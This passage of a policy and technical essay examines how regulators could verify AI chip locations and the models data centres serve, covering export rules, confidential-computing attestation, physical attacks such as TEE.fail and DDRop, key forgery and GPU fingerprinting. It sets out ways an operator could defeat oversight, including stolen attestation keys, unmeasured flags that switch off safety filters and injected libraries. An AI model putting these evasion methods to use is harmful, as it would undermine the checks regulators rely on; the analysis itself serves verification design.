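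Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is ten times the size of the example data centre but a small part of the total. Zakaria estimates in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that the United States alone has the computing power of more than 30 million H100s. Even if each covered GPU were as powerful as three H100s, 100,000 of them would provide only about one per cent of that computing power.

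Enrolling more chips would help, but the number enrolled is probably the wrong measure to watch. A smuggler has no reason to enrol a smuggled chip, so the chip will be missing from the system and never fail a location check. Catching it requires a list of every chip each customer bought, and someone to follow up on those that don't report a location. IAPS recommends a central registry for this purpose. Some missing chips will turn out to be broken, unsold or in storage, and a site visit is the most direct way to find out. CafeF reported in early December that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China, so this is a practical question for Nvidia.

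### The right place with the wrong user

A basic delay check discloses very little. The verifier learns that a particular chip was switched on, connected and within some distance of a landmark. It receives no model weights, code, prompts or customer names. IAPS stresses that the chip's owner makes a claim others can check, and that the method doesn't let anyone unilaterally monitor the chip's work. Fleet Intelligence is less narrow, because its power and utilisation readings show when and how heavily the chips are being used. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Still, a government that only wanted to know where chips are would not need most of what the agent collects.

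The drawback of this privacy is that the verifier doesn't learn who is using the chip. Suppose a Chinese company that may not buy advanced GPUs rents 1,000 of the 10,000 in Singapore and trains a model on them over the internet. Every chip still responds to the landmark in 3 milliseconds, and the check is still accurate, because it measures the distance from the landmark to the chip, which doesn't depend on where the customer is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection, arguing that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

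Remote rental is common. Zakaria estimates that China has access to almost a million H100s' worth of computing in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, about as much as all the Chinese-designed chips in China provide. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that two-fifths of China's AI computing comes from rented chips. Both figures come from the same publication, and Zakaria acknowledges that everyone's numbers are uncertain. If the figures are even roughly right, a perfect location check on every exported chip would still leave a large part of China's supply unaffected.

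The difference matters in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating for suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with the company by saying Nvidia had studied its deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. A complete count would be good evidence that the chips had not gone to China, but it would not show who had been renting them.

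The US government has responded with a legal rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides remote computing above a threshold to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million on the Commerce Department's scale of total processing performance. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, and the tenant with 1,000 of them in Singapore would exceed it. ChinaTalk points out that the rule doesn't apply to data centres in the US, so the rented computing could move from Malaysia to northern Virginia, where a location check would also pass.

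Enforcing the rule requires knowing who each tenant is and who ultimately owns it. A barred company could rent through a subsidiary or a shell company in a third country, and the chips would hold no record of the connection. If a workload check proved that the data centre served only the approved model, the regulator could rule out a tenant training its own model, but a barred company could still be one of the approved model's users. The regulator would have to identify customers from contracts, payment records and company registers.

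## Having the accelerator report what it runs

A regulator who wants to know which model the chips in Singapore are serving needs evidence from inside the machines. Hardware that can produce it is already on sale, because cloud customers have a similar problem. A company that rents a server has to trust the host not to read its data, and a developer that installs a model on someone else's machines has to trust the owner not to copy the weights. Confidential computing addresses both problems by running the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and letting a remote party check what the TEE started before sending it anything secret. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could request a report, verify it, and examine the code it identifies, which is almost the same procedure the customer follows.

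### From the factory to a signed report

Suppose the 10,000 GPUs sit in 1,250 servers of eight, and the regulator wants to check one server. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host machine. The manufacturer certifies this key, which in turn certifies a separate attestation key that signs the reports. The regulator can therefore follow a chain of certificates from any report back to the manufacturer.

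The server's main processor (CPU) needs protection too. Cloud companies usually divide a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor controls them and can normally read everything they hold in memory. Newer CPUs can instead run confidential virtual machines, encrypting their memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An earlier Intel design, SGX, protected a single program at a time and required specially written software, whereas a confidential virtual machine can run almost any software. The hypervisor still allocates the memory and can see which parts are in use, but not their contents.

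A virtual machine starts in stages. Its firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the inference software. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, s, before handing over control, and the CPU combines that hash with the value already in a protected register:

R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub>, H(s))

Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. A tampered kernel's hash enters the register before the kernel runs, so the kernel can't erase the evidence. The final value, R, depends on every stage and their order.

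The GPU has its own memory, which the CPU's encryption doesn't cover. According to ACM Queue's article on Nvidia's Hopper generation, the GPU closes off a region of this memory when it starts in confidential mode. One firewall blocks the CPU from that region over PCIe, the standard connection between the two chips, and another blocks other GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between GPUs. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine then checks the GPU's signed measurements and agrees on encryption keys with it. From then on, anyone watching the connection between CPU and GPU sees only ciphertext.

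The regulator now sends a nonce, and the server returns signed reports from the CPU and the GPUs. The regulator checks that the nonce is correct, that the signatures are valid and that the certificates lead back to Intel or AMD and to Nvidia. It compares the measurements with reference values, which are hashes of known-good firmware and software. It also checks the version numbers, since Gloria Z argues that everyone should treat a firmware version as insecure as soon as researchers find a serious flaw in it. Nvidia offers a service that checks this evidence, but a regulator who uses it depends on Nvidia for both the verdict and the key. The regulator can instead run its own verifier, and Nvidia's driver release notes list one for its GPUs.

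In a commercial system, the weights stay encrypted on the server's disk until the check succeeds. A key broker then releases the decryption key, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes. A server that loaded the model first would hold secrets before anyone had confirmed that it was safe. NVIDIA says the exchange typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

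Withholding the key restrains the operator only if someone else owns the model. If an outside developer owns M, a server running the wrong software never gets M in readable form. NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing to protect weights on customers' premises. But if the company in Singapore built M, it already has the weights and can load them, or any other model, without anyone's approval, so the regulator's only evidence is the report.

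### Tying the report to one model

The measurement described so far covers only the programs that the server started. The inference software reads the model's weights from a separate file after it starts. Approved software could therefore load an unapproved model unless the measurement also determines which weights file may be loaded.

Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference, has published a design that solves this problem, and Gloria Z describes it. The command that starts the virtual machine contains the hash of a configuration file, and the launch measurement covers that command. A small boot program, which the measurement also covers, runs before the application and enforces what the file requires. It also fetches the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the report that the CPU signs.

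For the data centre in Singapore, the configuration file c could contain H(M), the version of the inference software and the safety-filter settings. The boot program would hash the weights and stop if the result was not H(M). The signed report would then depend on the model through a short chain:

M → H(M) → c → H(c) → R → signed report

To load a different model, the operator would have to put that model's hash in c, which would change R. Removing the check from the boot program would also change R. The regulator therefore needs only a list of approved values of R, and the weights and configuration file can stay in the building.

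Someone still has to establish what each value of R stands for. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical program and can calculate R independently. Gloria Z notes that reproducible builds aren't yet normal practice. A common substitute is to have a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, compile the program and sign a record of the source it used.

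Most AI companies would not want to publish their inference software, so an auditor might have to read the code and watch the build on the company's premises. Gloria Z is unsure how much the company could hide from the auditor even then. Hiding the weights and the prompts probably does little harm, because they are only numbers that the program multiplies and adds. Hiding the architecture or parts of the software could be worse, because an auditor who sees only part of a complicated program might not be able to tell whether it is correct.

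The regulator also needs to know which outputs came from the server. The attested program can create a new key pair inside the TEE and put the public key in the signed report. Customers encrypt their requests with the public key, and the program signs each log entry with the private key. A valid signature then shows that the entry came from the software that R identifies. The operator can send the regulator commitments to these signed entries each day, as it would with ordinary logs.

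### What a matching measurement can miss

Meta designed WhatsApp's private processing to let AI features work on users' messages without Meta being able to read them. The security company Trail of Bits audited the design, and according to Gloria Z, its audit heavily emphasizes incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. A measurement can match its reference value while leaving out something that changes how the program behaves. Examples include feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), environment variables (values a program reads from the operating system) and the arguments passed to the program at startup.

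If the inference software in Singapore took an argument that turned off the safety filter, and the measurement covered the program but not its arguments, R would be the same with the filter on or off. Environment variables can be even more powerful. On Linux, one can make a program load an extra library before its own, which would let the operator insert new code without changing the program's hash. Gloria Z considers gaps like these perhaps the most likely way for such a scheme to fail, because the operator can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. The remedy is to put every such setting in the measured configuration file and have the boot program reject any setting not listed there, though finding them all is hard.

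A measurement taken at launch can also go out of date, and a new nonce doesn't fully solve this. The CPU signs whatever is in the registers, and those values change only when something records a change. If someone breaks into the kernel after launch and swaps a library, the next report will contain a new nonce but the old measurements. To limit what an intruder can use, the private-inference designs that Gloria Z reviewed aim for an image that contains the kernel, a start-up program and the application, with no remote login, command shell or package manager. They still need a kernel because the GPU needs a driver.

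Even a complete and current measurement only identifies the code, so a TEE will attest to a program that copies every prompt to the operator just as it will to one that keeps prompts secret. Nvidia tells customers that confidential computing does not certify a workload by itself and does not cover vulnerabilities in applications.

The claim that the data centre serves only M could fail this way without any tampering. Some inference software can apply adapters, small files of changes to a model's weights, while it is running. The file with hash H(M) would be in memory as declared, but the customer would be talking to a modified model. Or the program could forward requests to a different model in another building and return its answers. Gloria Z gives an innocent example of this, an AI assistant that runs in an Amazon enclave but sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude outside the enclave.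 To rule out both problems, a reviewer would have to check the code against the specific rule, and the measured configuration would have to block adapters and any unnecessary network connections.

That review has to be repeated because each software update produces a new R, and inference software changes often. The regulator has to stop accepting versions with known flaws and approve their replacements quickly, or it will penalise operators for installing security patches. The report covers only the virtual machine that requested it, so other work on the same server has to be checked through compute accounting.

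### How many GPUs one report can cover

Large models need several GPUs, so attestation limited to one would be of little use here. Ansari's April 2026 survey states that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work across several of them, and concludes that TEEs suit small, single-GPU checks better than frontier training. Ansari's source for the lack of support is 2025 work by Petrie and colleagues, who also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding it in its next generation.

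It was already out of date when the survey appeared. In March 2026 the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced a production deployment on Nvidia's HGX B200 servers, with encrypted traffic between GPUs and attestation of both CPUs and GPUs. The source is a press release about Corvex's own verification, but Nvidia's documentation supports the broader point.

The older Hopper chips can work together in a mode called Protected PCIe. According to Nvidia, this mode places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them inside one confidential virtual machine, and the attestation also covers the switches. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance, so an operator willing to attach probes to the hardware could read data traveling between the GPUs.

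Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption circuits in the link itself. A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, says they run at close to the link's full speed. The release notes for version 580 of Nvidia's driver listed support for only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, but a user in the forum thread later reported that eight worked with version 590. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which lists hardware for the company's confidential-container software, now includes the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU configurations.

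Nvidia promises to secure a much larger unit with Vera Rubin, its newest platform. The company's product page describes a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single security domain, and Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale TEE. However, the list of supported platforms still did not include Rubin at the end of November 2026. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Rubin racks are running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not whether anyone has switched on the confidential mode.

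| Generation | Largest unit in one security domain | Traffic between GPUs | Evidence of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | On Nvidia's container list |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted at close to full speed | B200 on the container list; Nvidia has published tests on the B300 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain | Nvidia's product descriptions; not on the container list |

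For the example data centre, eight-GPU units would produce 1,250 sets of evidence, and Rubin racks would reduce that to 139. An automated check could handle either number. Eight GPUs can also serve some very large models. Nvidia's speed tests used a model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 server.

Training a frontier model is harder to cover because one job runs across thousands of GPUs. The ordinary network between servers or racks lies outside all of these security domains, so the training software would have to encrypt that traffic and confirm that every other machine had passed attestation. Ansari's caution about frontier training runs is therefore reasonable, although the claim about single GPUs is not.

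Nvidia's container software requires an operator to put all of a server's GPUs in confidential mode and assign them to the same virtual machine. This is inconvenient for a cloud company that rents out GPUs one at a time, but it helps the regulator, because an operator who follows the supported configuration has no GPUs in that server free for other work while the virtual machine is running.

A regulator also can't wait for the older chips to go out of use. Observer reports that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper processors have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Accepting only Blackwell and later chips would therefore exclude hardware still in demand, while accepting Hopper would mean allowing the unencrypted links or limiting each job to one GPU.

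### How much speed an operator gives up

Nvidia measured how confidential mode affects performance by running the same virtual machine with the mode on and off. It used a B300 server with an Intel CPU, running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model, at 8-bit precision. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long, and Nvidia varied the prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

| Requests at once | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
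|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Nvidia advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of these fourteen results are that good. The average loss is just under 4 per cent. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that equals the output of about 390 GPUs, and the worst result equals the output of 750.

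Nvidia attributes the slowdown to a small delay that encryption adds each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, and to the lower bandwidth of encrypted transfers between the two. Because of the delay, work sent in many small pieces slows down more than work sent in a few large ones. Software can recover some of the lost speed, for example by recording a sequence of GPU operations and launching it as a single unit. The test used inference software with changes of this kind, so an operator with older software might see a larger slowdown.

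These are a vendor's figures for one model on one type of server, and they leave out some of the overhead. The comparison machine was already a virtual machine, so an operator that now runs its software directly on the hardware would also face any slowdown from virtualisation. Nvidia says it measured the time to the first token, the delay that users of a chat service would notice most, but its table of results omits it. The figures also exclude the time needed to hash the weights at start-up. At one byte per parameter, the Qwen model takes up about 400 gigabytes, which would take a little over three minutes to hash at 2 gigabytes a second.

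Even with these additions, attestation uses little capacity for what the regulator gets. The main cryptographic alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else and doesn't depend on a key inside a chip. Gloria Z reports that using such a proof to show which model produced an output slows inference by several orders of magnitude. No commercial service could run a thousand times slower, though an operator might accept losing 4 or even 8 per cent of its capacity to satisfy a regulator.

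### Evaluations inside a TEE

Attestation can also show how a model performed on a test, a use that O'Gara and colleagues include among the main ones for hardware-enabled mechanisms. Ansari writes that a developer could use a TEE to show that it had not trained on a prohibited dataset or that its training compute had stayed below a limit.

In an evaluation like the one *Attestable Audits* demonstrated, the TEE can sign the score together with the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program. The signed result is most useful alongside a report from the data centre that gives the hash of the model its servers loaded. If that hash matches the one from the evaluation, the regulator knows that the servers loaded the same weights that passed the test. However, a developer that tests its model at 16-bit precision and serves it at 8-bit will have two files with different hashes, and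 the regulator would have to decide whether the 8-bit version needs its own test.

Gloria Z cautions that research on TEE-based verification has mostly used small models inside a CPU's enclave, and that nobody has yet shown it working with frontier models in production. CPUs are much slower than GPUs at this arithmetic, so a long evaluation of a large model on a CPU would be impractical. Judging by Nvidia's figures, moving the work to confidential GPUs would remove most of that slowdown. An evaluation is also an easier job than a live service because it can run on a few machines for a few days, with software that doesn't change during the run.

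### Private inference as a precedent

Commercial services already use attestation on a larger scale. Gloria Z describes a pattern shared by Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil, in which the user's app asks a server for an attestation, checks it, and opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The companies also publish logs of their software releases or give outsiders ways to audit the code, so that the person checking a measurement can learn something about the software it matches. Nvidia says its GPUs will support Apple's version, Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests on Apple's servers.

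These services are designed to show that the company can't read its users' prompts. Gloria Z thinks it would be a relatively small step to also show a regulator that the company follows a given rule. The company would add the rule to the attested code, for instance by sending every request through a safety classifier or writing a summary of each job to a tamper-evident log. Reviewers would then check that the code follows the rule and protects privacy. Flagged conversations could go to a second private system, which would make the moderation decision.

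Attestation is attractive mainly because companies have their own reasons to pay for it. Customers want private AI, and the companies that sell it have to solve many of the same problems as a regulator, such as attesting to models too large for one chip and letting outsiders audit software that contains trade secrets. But their threat model is milder, because private inference only has to protect users from a provider that might cut corners, not from a government.

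Routing is a problem for both users of private services and regulators. Users worry that the operator will single out one person and send that person's requests to a compromised server, so the services hide who is asking, often with relays. A dishonest operator facing a regulator would want to send the regulator's checks to compliant servers and other work elsewhere.

Customers' apps could help if they all refused to connect to any server whose measurement was not on the public list. Each connection would then also be a check on the operator, who could not easily tell which connections the regulator was watching. This would make it hard to serve an unapproved model to the public. It would not cover work that never passes through a customer's app, and a company that wanted to use a forbidden model might well keep it for its own staff.

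## Judging whether the report could be forged

An attestation depends on secrets inside the hardware, and the party being checked owns that hardware. Confidential computing, as NVIDIA describes it, hides models and data from the server's operating system, hypervisor and administrators, so it mostly protects against software attacks. Gloria Z notes that cloud companies normally rely on security cameras and locked cages to stop a rogue employee from physically tampering with the machines.

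In the Singapore example, the operator owns the cages and cameras, so it can take a server to a workshop for a month without anyone outside the company knowing. Ansari cites a RAND report which found that the H100's existing security features, designed for shared cloud servers, do not protect the GPU from physical attack.

### Physical attacks since 2025

In 2025 two independent groups published physical attacks, called WireTap and Battering RAM, on Intel's older SGX technology. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both were specific to third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory. That October, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extended WireTap into a new attack, TEE.fail, that works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, including those with Intel's fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors.

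TEE.fail matters more here because, as SecurityWeek reports, it works against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which provide the confidential virtual machines that AI servers now use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers recovered private signing keys even with an extra AMD protection switched on. They also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. The key inside the GPU may still be safe after such an attack, but the GPU's report covers only the GPU, and the regulator needs the CPU's report to know which software is using the GPU.

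Another attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google took full control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX and forged attestations. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. The attacker needs software control of the server, brief physical access and a device that costs less than $200. The owner of a data centre can easily meet these conditions, even though they may reassure a cloud customer.

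Both manufacturers replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. AMD gave the same answer about a separate finding in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access. AMD describes these fixes as an additional layer of defence.

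These replies are reasonable for a product sold to cloud customers. The Hacker News found no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. But they create a practical problem for a regulator, because the usual rule is to reject any version with a known flaw until the operator installs the fix. SC Media reports that a simple software patch can't fix DDRop, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to reject every TDX server.

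### What a stolen key allows

Suppose the operator in Singapore has taken the attestation key from one server. The regulator sends a nonce, n. On an ordinary computer, the operator writes a report containing n and the approved measurement R, then signs it with the stolen key. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, and R is on the approved list. So the regulator accepts the report, even though the server could be running any model.

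If the regulator checks only those four things, the operator could use one stolen key to forge answers for every server in the building. The regulator can make this much harder by keeping a list of the keys in all 1,250 servers and demanding a separate answer from each. The operator would then have to steal a key for every server it wanted to misuse.

The manufacturer could forge a report without stealing a key, by certifying a new one for a chip that doesn't exist. This requires no laboratory and leaves no trace on any chip. Checking keys against a list doesn't protect against it if the manufacturer supplied the list. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the most difficult part of the hardware to accept.

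Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a genuine report identifies the processor model, the version of its internal code and the software it started, but not where the processor is. An operator can therefore produce valid reports from an untouched processor in its own workshop. A delay-based location check usually relies on the same kind of key that signs these reports, so a decoy in Singapore with a stolen key could pass it.

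The connection to the server is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that links an attestation to an encrypted connection. The team tested seven ways of linking them, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection. A customer's app could approve a genuine server and then send its prompts to a different machine. The flaw affected Meta's private processing for WhatsApp, a commercial service that regulators might hope to copy. The flaw also makes customers' apps less reliable as a constant check on the operator.

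### Guarding the building

One response is to have someone vouch for the chip's location as well as the chip itself. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call this "Proof of Cloud" and compare two versions. In Intel's, each machine generates an identity when the cloud company installs it, and the cloud company signs a statement that the identity belongs to its fleet. The hardware adds the identity to every attestation, so the verifier can check it against the signed statement. Flashbots, which employs both researchers, developed a version with two separate roots of trust, one from the chip's manufacturer and one from the owner of the infrastructure. Unlike Intel's, it also checks the hypervisor, but it is harder to integrate.

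Both versions rely on the cloud provider to protect its machines. They could work well if the company under scrutiny rents its GPUs from an independent provider, but if it owns the data centre, it would be vouching for itself. Even an honest provider's records can be out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a machine removed from the data centre can keep producing valid proofs until its endorsement expires or the provider updates the inventory.

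Where the stakes are higher, the verifier could help guard the building. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch and what happens around the perimeter. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio or acoustic signals and send the verifier only an alarm. The guards would come from diverse backgrounds, and inspectors would examine random samples of the equipment.

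Guards would make attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop much harder, because these attacks require physical access to the server. Guards would not stop a manufacturer from certifying a false key, and they can protect a real key only once they are in place. If the operator had physical access to the servers before then, it may already have extracted the keys. Either the guarding has to start at the factory, or the servers need new keys once the building is secure. Cankaya acknowledges that a full design must secure every stage of the equipment's life and leaves that for later work.

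### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

A tamper-proof device would resist every attempt to open or alter it, while a tamper-evident device may be opened or altered, but an inspector can tell afterwards. Ansari argues that governance needs only tamper evidence, at least against states, and suggests that inspectors could cut open sample chips and check a chip registry for inconsistencies.

The recent attacks make this harder because they don't require opening the processor. A chip whose key has been stolen might look untouched under a microscope, so seals would have to cover the whole server, including its memory.

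If tampering does leave a visible trace, the list of keys makes inspections much more likely to find it. An operator who wants to misuse 12 of the 1,250 servers, about one per cent, needs a stolen key for each. Inspectors who examine 100 servers at random then have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 12. If one stolen key were enough for the whole building, they would have only an 8 per cent chance of finding the server it came from.

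A device could also respond to tampering. The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would wipe its secrets if someone broke in, and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. They expect that a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the H100 has some protection against reinstalling old, flawed firmware, but rates it as probably not secure enough, so new chips may be necessary. Cankaya doubts that anyone will achieve full assurance against a highly capable adversary soon, if ever, and treats seals as a useful extra layer of protection.

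### More keys and open designs

If one manufacturer's key isn't trustworthy enough, a verifier could require signatures from several manufacturers' keys, as Gloria Z suggests. A forger would then need every key. That makes forgery harder only if getting each one takes a separate effort. A report signed by both an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU has two roots of trust, but both companies are American, so it would not reassure a Chinese verifier worried about the US government. A single physical attack can also work on chips from more than one manufacturer, as TEE.fail did on Intel's and AMD's processors.

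Cankaya applies the same idea to monitoring devices on the data centre's network. Several very simple devices from different supply chains would compute the same hash and compare results. An attacker would have to compromise all of them at once and make them produce the same plausible output.

Open designs address a different weakness, which is that outsiders can't examine the part of the chip they rely on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and the researchers had to reconstruct how its parts fit together. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for the security component at the root of such a system. Petrie and colleagues recommend using one of the two in their enclosure, and Gloria Z points out that some open designs have already reached commercial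 products, including Chromebooks.

A published design lets rival experts look for mistakes and deliberate backdoors, but it doesn't prove that the factory built what the design shows. Gloria Z concedes that fabrication and the supply chain are still opaque, and that sending an auditor into the factory only means trusting the auditor instead. An open design also wouldn't automatically stop an attack on the memory next to the chip.

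### Recognising the GPU itself

Tee and Happel propose to identify a GPU by its physical quirks, since no two chips are manufactured exactly alike. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which differs from one GPU to another. A number called a seed changes which parts of the chip take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the GPU is sold, the verifier records its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds that it has not sent before and compares the GPU's answer with the recorded fingerprint.

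Tee and Happel ran two seeds ten times each on 24 rented H200 GPUs, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran the test twice and kept the better match, accuracy reached 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that had a lower bound of 98.5 per cent.

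This is a promising result from a small test. At 98.5 per cent accuracy, a check of 10,000 GPUs would misidentify 150. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more fingerprints per chip. They have yet to show that a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use, or that an adversary can't simulate a GPU well enough to fake its answer. They suggest keeping a stock of different fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary who defeats the known ones might still face a new one.

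Timing is a bigger obstacle for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a location check depends on differences of milliseconds. An operator who made the program run one per cent faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, would gain 29 milliseconds. At 100 km per millisecond, that would be enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong.

A perfect fingerprint could expose a decoy or an invented chip if someone other than the manufacturer had recorded the fingerprints. But it would identify only the GPU that answered, not the model it was serving, so the regulator would still need other evidence about the software.

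### Should rivals try to build a chip they both trust?

Supporters of trusted chips want hardware that would make much of the guarding unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that with a strong enough version of Petrie and colleagues' device, states could verify compliance remotely, without needing to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they accept that early ones may have to compromise on security. Ansari lists the device among four research priorities. Gloria Z is also optimistic about open hardware, because components shared by parties that distrust each other, such as cryptographic algorithms and the Linux kernel, have tended to become public goods.

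Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" efforts to make processors or AI accelerators that two rival states can trust. One reason is that backdoors can be very hard to detect. Researchers have built one without adding circuits or changing the layout, by altering only the distribution of the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

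The alternative is to let each side trust only its own devices. A verifier's device inside the data centre would send its results out through an optical fibre, and a splitter would give the prover a copy. The prover would recompute the results on its own hardware to check that the device had sent nothing else. The prover could also receive the signal and retransmit it, which would remove any message hidden in the light or its timing. A second splitter would then let the verifier check that the content had not changed. Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts such as the splitter, which can be just two strands of glass fused together.

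Cankaya has the better argument for an agreement that states need within the next few years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or at least five and a half years in total. Cankaya aims for weeks or months, using equipment that mostly exists. Hidden backdoors are also a problem for Ansari's own standard, because inspectors can't rely on traces of tampering if the most dangerous kind leaves almost none.

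But Cankaya's approach also has major drawbacks. It needs guards and secure enclosures at every site, and each state still needs a device it can independently trust, which Cankaya admits isn't easy. The design is also a working draft that has not reached laboratory testing. And the nuclear record is more discouraging for a complete AI accelerator than for a small security component. Work on OpenTitan and Caliptra therefore seems worthwhile even if no treaty depends on them, since a domestic regulator could use the results without convincing a rival state.

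### What an attestation is worth against each adversary

Attestation can be good evidence about a company that wants to avoid a rule. Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software, though that assumption looks less safe since the DDRop researchers released the design and code for a device costing under $200. A company could easily afford the device, but it would have to involve employees who might report it, and it would risk losing customers and its licence to operate. Forging reports is probably not worth the risk for most companies if the regulator keeps a list of keys, runs its own verifier and sometimes inspects servers. Gloria Z would look first for complacency by the verifier, such as ignored key revocations or signature checks that have no effect.

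A criminal group that runs its own servers and has friendly local authorities has the chips, plenty of time and little fear of an inspection. A valid signature from those servers is weak evidence, because stealing a few keys is the kind of selective attack that Ansari expects from such a group. The attestation keeps most of its value if the group instead rents from an independent cloud company that guards its machines and vouches for them.

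Between states, the risk of forgery depends on who is checking whom. If the United States is checking a Chinese data centre full of Nvidia GPUs, it might trust Nvidia's certificates, but Chinese laboratories could extract keys from the chips. If China is checking an American data centre, it also has to worry that the US government could get false keys certified. An attestation alone would not justify much confidence in either case. It can still make covert cheating harder, because a forged report has to agree with everything else the verifier can measure, including the results of rerunning some of the declared work.

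## Rechecking a sample of the recorded work

A verifier who doubts a chip's signature can have someone rerun the work recorded in a random sample of the log entries that the operator has committed to. A stolen attestation key doesn't help anyone cheat this check, because anyone with the same inputs can repeat the arithmetic. But rerunning a request requires the prompt and the model's weights. The operator doesn't want the verifier's computers to have access to these, and the verifier has no reason to believe a rerun on the operator's computers.

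### One request through Cankaya's design

To get around this problem, Cankaya's working paper sets out a detailed plan that separates collecting evidence from judging it. Collection runs continuously, covers all the work, and relies on network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. Taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to tap and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt exchange.

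Suppose the company in Singapore divides its 10,000 GPUs into pods of 250, and the verifier puts a tap on every cable that carries requests into a pod and answers out of it. A customer then asks the model to summarise a contract.

1. The request enters the pod and the summary leaves over the same cable. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, such as file transfers and other customers' requests.
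2. The tap hashes this traffic in small groups of packets, without working out which bytes belong to which request, and sends only the hashes out of the building. It adds no timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide stolen data in their last digits.
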